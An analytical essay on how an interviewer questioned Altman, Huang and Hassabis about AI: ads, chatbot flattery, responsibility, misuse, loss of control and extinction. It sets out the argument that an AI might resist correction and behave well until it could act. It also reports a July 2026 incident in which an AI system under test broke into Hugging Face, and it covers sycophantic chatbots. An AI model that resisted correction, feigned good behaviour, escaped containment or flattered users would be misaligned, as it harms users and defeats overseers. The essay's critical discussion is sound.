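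Advertising has a respectable purpose here, to let people who can't pay use the product more. OpenAI may also be keeping its promise about the answers. In March, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust, though those measures can't show whether that trust is deserved. But OpenAI's incentive has changed since Altman spoke to Abram. Ads appear in conversations, so longer and more frequent conversations give OpenAI more places to put them. A billion dollars a year is also less than a dollar for each weekly user, so OpenAI has plenty of reason to seek more.

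### Flattery and dependence

Abram followed up best on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. When she asked Altman for a mistake that would change how he works, he said the worst thing ChatGPT had done so far was to flatter people too much. Most users found it annoying, but it encouraged delusions in some who were in a fragile mental state. OpenAI had placed the problem well below bioweapons on its list of risks, and it was not what the company tested for most.

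Abram then asked Altman when he had felt like the scientists who look at their creation and think, "What have we done?" He recalled a conversation with a researcher about how one person can make a small tweak to ChatGPT's personality and change how it talks to everybody. He said no one in history had been able to have billions of conversations a day, and that this was an enormous amount of power for one individual. Abram asked what he thought next. He said they had discussed procedures, such as how to test a change of personality and how to tell people about it. He didn't describe any procedure that OpenAI had adopted or say who could veto a change, and she didn't follow up.

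She did return to flattery, asking how making GPT-5 less of a yes-man would affect people and how OpenAI steers it. He said the company shows the model examples of the responses it wants, and the model picks up a general personality from them. He found it heartbreaking that some users had asked for the old version back, saying that nobody in their lives, not even a parent, had ever been supportive of them. He thought some encouragement might be worth keeping.

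Within days of this answer, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, the older model that many of those users loved. This set off the largest user backlash in the company's history, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, from August 2025. OpenAI restored access within about a week. Altman told reporters at the dinner that OpenAI had "screwed some things up", and Platformer explains that the company had assumed almost everyone would be happy with a better model. Yet Altman had described the grieving users to Abram in an interview where he spoke of the launch as still to come, so he knew about their attachment before the company removed the model.

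He also told the reporters that only a very small percentage of people have such relationships with a chatbot. A tenth of one percent of 1.2 billion weekly users would be 1.2 million people. Elgan reports that OpenAI's teen version, from August 2026, is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user, so the company now treats such attachment as a risk, at least for the young.

### Who is responsible

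Abram told Altman that people often give AI companies almost full responsibility for the future, "but we're the ones using it", and that we elect the people who will regulate it. She wanted to know what he would ask of the rest of us. Her question wasn't about specific federal rules, though she invited him to mention some.

There is a good case for her view. Her examples, sanitation and protections for workers, needed public pressure and new laws, and no company could have supplied them alone. Users can also have a direct effect, as they did when their complaints brought back GPT-4o. People who believe that a few executives will decide everything have little reason to vote or complain, and Abram wants to counter that helplessness.

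The objection is that responsibility ought to follow control, and control over AI is very unequal. A user can stop using ChatGPT, and a voter gets one vote every few years that has to cover many other issues too. In an afternoon, OpenAI can change how ChatGPT speaks to more than a billion people. Talking about shared responsibility, especially with the head of OpenAI, can make these roles sound more equal than they are.

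Altman's reply shows how easily this happens. He compared AI to the transistor, a great discovery that made its way into everything until people stopped thinking about the companies behind it and thought instead about what Apple did with the iPhone and what TikTok built on top of that. He said AI companies will likewise add one layer and others will build the next. But OpenAI routinely changes how ChatGPT behaves after people have started using it, which a transistor maker can't do to a phone that contains its transistors. The best argument against Altman's comparison is the story he told later in the same interview about the researcher and the small tweak.

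Abram summed up Altman's request to millions of people as building on AI well. Her question had been about users and voters, but her summary left out voters. When she later asked how viewers should prepare, Altman's main advice was to use the tools, and Hassabis said the same in 2026 when she asked how people could take part. That is sensible advice for someone looking for work, but neither man suggested anything that viewers might demand of OpenAI or Google.

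## How she treats misuse, loss of control and extinction

Abram has also asked her guests about misuse and loss of control, two dangers that could be far worse than flattery, lost jobs and fake videos. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist who gets a chatbot to help design a virus. Loss of control means an AI system causes harm by acting against its instructions, and nobody can reliably correct it. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to outside computers and keep working after its engineers try to shut it down.

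Misuse and loss of control need different remedies. An AI that always obeyed would solve the problem of control, but it would also obey the terrorist, so its developer would have to make it refuse some people. In the worst case, either danger could kill everyone, which is what people mean by extinction from AI.

### Huang and the well-meaning machine

About 32 minutes into the January 2025 interview with Huang, Abram said that news media tend to focus on what could go wrong with futures like the one he had described. She said this makes sense because a lot could go wrong. She and Huang agreed that people should talk about these problems to prevent them. She asked what "buckets" he thinks about when he worries.

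Huang started with bias, toxic language, chatbots that confidently make things up, fake news, and AI that impersonates a specific person. Then he turned to accidents. A self-driving car may try to drive properly but fail to detect something or turn too aggressively. Or the AI may make the right decision, but the machine breaks down just as it tries to act. His model for preventing such accidents is aviation, where a plane has three flight computers and two pilots, and air traffic controllers and other pilots are also watching. He thinks engineers should design AI safety systems as a "community" in the same way.

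This works well for the kind of failure he has in mind. If each of three computers fails on one flight in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together on about one flight in a billion. But if they all run the same faulty program, a single bug can make all three fail. Three copies of an AI model with the wrong goal would have the same problem. Models from different companies would make better watchdogs, although they would still share much of their training data and methods.

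In both Sozai's transcript and Voicenotes' *jensen huangs journey from gpus to ai revolution*, Huang describes a system that "wants to do the right thing" but performs badly. People who fear loss of control doubt that an AI will want the right thing, and his answer doesn't cover that case. Abram didn't raise this and next asked about the technical limits on computing.

Huang later predicted that AI would become superhuman at some things within a decade. He told her he already knew how that felt, because thousands of his employees are better at their jobs than he would be, and he has never felt unnecessary. The comparison is reassuring about self-esteem but not about control, because Huang can fire those employees, and they depend on the same laws and breathable air as he does.

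Huang never told Abram that he feared extinction, and he has since become more dismissive of the risk. In *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*, Ticong (2025) reported that Huang called an AI takeover "extremely unlikely" and argued that AI is getting safer as it gets stronger. In July 2026, he called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense" and warned policymakers not to be guided by "science fiction" (Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, 2026). He said that scaring workers and companies away from AI was the greater danger.

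Huang suggested to Axios that some companies invoke safety because they hope for regulations that favor them. That may be true of some, but Nvidia also has an interest, because it sells chips to AI companies and would lose business if governments slowed them down. Axios (2026) reports that he gave the interview at the opening of a factory that makes AI equipment for Nvidia. He also said governments shouldn't restrict AI because of scenarios that haven't happened. That rule is sensible for most products, because a carmaker can recall a model after the first few crashes, but it fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to respond. Huang's "science fiction" objection is also odd, because he told Abram that everyone having a personal R2-D2 for life was "a certainty now".

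### Altman's puzzle

Abram's interview with Altman in August 2025 touched on loss of control and misuse before she asked about extinction. When she asked what superintelligence meant, he described a system that could direct AI research better than OpenAI's whole research team and run the company better than he could. She next asked about scientific discovery, not about who would then be in charge of OpenAI. Later Altman forecast misuse of a model his own company would be selling. He imagined GPT-6 discovering new science. People would find it "extremely scary", he said, that others were using such models to create new biosecurity threats, and then they would adapt. Abram replied that she was thinking about having kids, and asked him for advice on parenting.

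She brought up extinction near the end, in a question she said she hadn't planned. While preparing, she had talked to people who build tools with AI and expect a very useful future, and to people in the labs who say that what they are building is "going to kill us all". She asked what she was missing about the two groups.

In The Singju Post's transcript, Altman says he finds it hard to understand people who believe this and still work 100 hours a week to build AI. If he believed it, he might live out his last days on a farm, campaign to stop AI or work more on safety, but he doesn't think he would build it. He assumes they are sincere and guesses that there is "some psychological issue there". He then asks Abram for her opinion.

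She said she always presses people for specifics and hears the same few answers on this subject. "I don't think we need to get into this on an optimistic show," she said, but she mentioned two. In one, an AI trying to accomplish a task over-accomplishes it. In the other, people come to rely on AI too much, to the point of having an AI as president, which she had heard Altman discuss. She said she might not have talked to enough people yet, or perhaps the person in the laboratory thinks AI will be incredibly good 99 percent of the time and might be a disaster 1 percent of the time.

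Altman said he could totally understand that person, who would be working to raise the 99 to 99.5. Abram then asked what question she should put to her next guest.

Abram gave the 1 percent figure as a guess at how somebody else might think, not as her own estimate, and Altman didn't adopt it as his either. But he described a worse outcome than her "disaster", saying the world "gets wiped out".

A 1 percent chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, more than die from all causes in a normal year. Raising the odds of a good outcome from 99 to 99.5 percent would halve the risk and save 40 million lives in expectation. A researcher who made even a thousandth of that difference would save 40,000 lives, so a person who believes these numbers has a good reason to work very long hours on safety.

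But they don't yet give that person a reason to build AI. If nobody built it, the risk would be zero instead of half a percent. The usual justification also depends on the belief that somebody else will build it anyway and take less care, but neither of them mentioned this.

Altman knew the argument well. In May 2015 he wrote to Elon Musk, in an email that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI with others that December. In a February 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman had called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 he and Hassabis both signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which said that reducing the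 risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

So it's hard to take his bafflement entirely at face value. The most charitable reading is that he was distinguishing people who say AI will kill everyone from people, like him, who say it might. That distinction is real, but we still don't know how likely he thinks extinction is. Abram could have asked him for his own estimate instead of the hypothetical one.

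### The argument they skipped

An over-accomplished task sounds like a clumsy accident, and viewers may wonder why anyone would expect it to end the world. The full argument has a few more steps:

1. Companies will build AI systems that plan and act better than people do, and will let them work largely on their own.
2. Developers can't write such a system's goals into it directly. They train it until it behaves well in tests, and it may come out with a goal that differs from the one they intended.
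3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running, gains resources and prevents people from changing the goal. A system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction, and to behave well until it could.
4. If the system is capable enough, it will succeed in resisting, and people may die because they are in its way or because it uses up what they need to live.

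This argument doesn't assume that the AI hates anyone. An AI whose goal is to shorten a hospital's waiting list could remove sick people from the list, and staff who tried to change its settings would be an obstacle to that goal.

Viewers are least likely to know the claim about training. The guest on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) is Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about this danger. The episode covers whether anyone can predict the behavior of a system that people have "grown" rather than "crafted", and how the "alien drives" that emerge in training make it harder to control. This difference is also relevant to Huang's comparison with flight computers, because engineers write flight software line by line and can inspect it.

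Critics can object at any step. Training may produce goals that are close enough to the intended ones, a system may never develop lasting goals of its own, and people may catch the first failures while they are still small. The estimated chance of catastrophe depends heavily on how likely a person thinks each step is. Somebody who gives each of the four steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the steps before it hold, gets a 41 percent chance of catastrophe. At 30 percent for each step, the chance is below 1 percent. Abram's two camps could therefore agree on the structure of the argument and still disagree as much as she found, with no psychological issue on either side.

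### Hassabis, misuse and AI that goes rogue

Eight months later, in the Hassabis interview, Abram said that real optimism includes "fully thinking through the ways in which something can go wrong" and working out how to prevent it. She picked out the Jenga block for AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the war game StarCraft II. She said that the engineers in the videos cheer as it crushes human players, and that someone who didn't build it might wonder, "What if that's real?"

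After that vivid introduction to military AI, Abram asked Hassabis a gentler question. She said she wouldn't discuss specific companies or terms of service because she wanted the conversation to stay useful for ten years. She then asked what he would hope governments used AI for if he could wave a magic wand.

He said he wanted to support all democratically elected governments, and suggested using AI in public health, education and energy grids. DeepMind's systems had saved 30 percent of the energy used to cool Google's data centers. He praised Singapore and the United Arab Emirates for taking up uses like these, though the Emirates are ruled by monarchs. He said little about armies, only that geopolitics was complicated and that AI had both civilian and military uses.

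Abram asked Hassabis what he hoped for, but she could also have asked what he would refuse to build. In February 2025, Google had dropped a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, in an announcement that Hassabis wrote with a colleague, James Manyika. That decision will matter for at least ten years, so a question about it would have fitted her rule. Abram wrote in a post promoting the interview that, as far as she knows, it contains his only recent comments on governments and militaries using AI, which makes the missing follow-up more of a pity.

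Hassabis then brought up two larger dangers himself: that individuals or nations will use AI for harm, and that AI will "go rogue" as companies build agents that complete whole tasks on their own. To prevent the second, developers would have to specify goals clearly enough, make sure the systems follow them exactly, and leave them no way around the guardrails. He called this an incredibly hard technical challenge and expected it to matter within three or four years. When Abram asked what people worry about too little, he named the same two dangers. He called for much more research, and for the leading laboratories to cooperate across borders with universities and the government institutes that study AI safety.

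These remarks contain much of what was missing from the Altman interview. Hassabis says that specifying goals is difficult, that a system might get around its limits, and that both problems get harder as AI becomes more capable. He doesn't explain why a system would resist correction, and Abram doesn't ask for an example, though she is usually very good at doing so.

She did better on the pace of development. She quoted his remark to the *Guardian* that he would have left AI in the laboratory longer, and asked what the world had gained and lost when ChatGPT changed the plan. He had wanted an effort like CERN, the physics laboratory that many countries run together, in which the best scientists would make sure they understood each step on the way to AGI. It might have taken one or two decades longer, but in the meantime people would have benefited from specialized tools like AlphaFold.

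Instead, he said, everyone is locked into a "ferocious commercial pressure race", along with rivalry between the United States and China. He also saw advantages in this. Progress is faster, the public gets AI only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, and society can adjust in stages. Millions of users also find flaws that no company would find by itself. This helps with flaws that show up in ordinary use, but it protects less against a system that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave.

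The value of a slower path to AGI depends heavily on the size of the extinction risk. About 60 million people die each year, so if AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 60 million preventable deaths. Halving a 1 percent risk of extinction would save fewer lives, 40 million in expectation. But if specialized tools delivered half of AGI's benefit during the delay, the preventable deaths would fall to 30 million, and the slower path would save more lives overall. Halving a 10 percent risk would save 400 million lives in expectation, enough to justify the delay with or without those tools. These figures exclude future generations, who would be a further reason for caution.

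Hassabis's position also helps with the puzzle that Altman couldn't solve. He takes the danger seriously and would have preferred to go slower, but he builds AI anyway because, as a "pragmatic engineer", he has to deal with the world as he finds it. But every competitor can say the same, and together they create the conditions that each says he has to deal with. Hassabis runs one of the few laboratories whose choices could change the pace, so the natural follow-up question was what Google would do if its main rivals offered to slow down.

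The Hassabis interview covers danger in more depth than the Altman interview. Abram brought a prop for the subject, raised it well before the end, and came back to Hassabis's concerns after a long discussion of games. With Altman, extinction was an afterthought, and they talked mostly about the psychology of people who fear it. The guests account for some of the difference, since Hassabis volunteered his two worries and Altman answered her question with a question of his own. The difference doesn't show that Abram changed her mind between the interviews, because she had already told Huang in January 2025 that her show's approach was to look at the big challenges so that people could overcome them.

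### A break-in and the calls to slow down

An incident in July 2026 partly tested these fears. During an OpenAI test, an AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, calls it a "rogue AI attack" that alarmed cybersecurity experts. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help his company's community build cyber defenses, and said the two companies were having good conversations.

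The break-in is evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain a system it is testing, and that outsiders can be harmed by the failure. Eight days before Delangue's first interview about the break-in, Huang demanded that governments ignore dangers that haven't materialized. The break-in makes that demand look less safe. If the system broke in because doing so helped it complete its test, it would also be a real case of the over-accomplished task that Abram mentioned to Altman. But the break-in is much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument. Loss of control in the full sense requires a system that people can't reliably correct, and extinction is a far more extreme outcome than a break-in that ends with two companies negotiating over computing power.

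Calls to slow AI down had lost much of the public's attention before the break-in. *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, published by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy in March 2026, says that more than 30,000 people signed an open letter demanding a pause, but that the public then moved on and started using AI for work, school and planning children's birthday parties. The break-in brought back some of the urgency, and AI safety researchers called for a federal investigation, a narrower demand than a pause. That month, according to Axios, the Trump administration was pushing for rapid adoption of AI while treating some of the most advanced systems as a national-security risk.

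Abram seems not to have made an episode mainly about the dangers of AI, either before or since the Hassabis interview. The subject can draw a large audience on YouTube, where the documentary *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* has had more than 10 million views. The documentary is by AI in Context, a channel run by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The makers felt they still had not stated their central message directly, so in March 2026 they released another video to go through the whole argument at least once.
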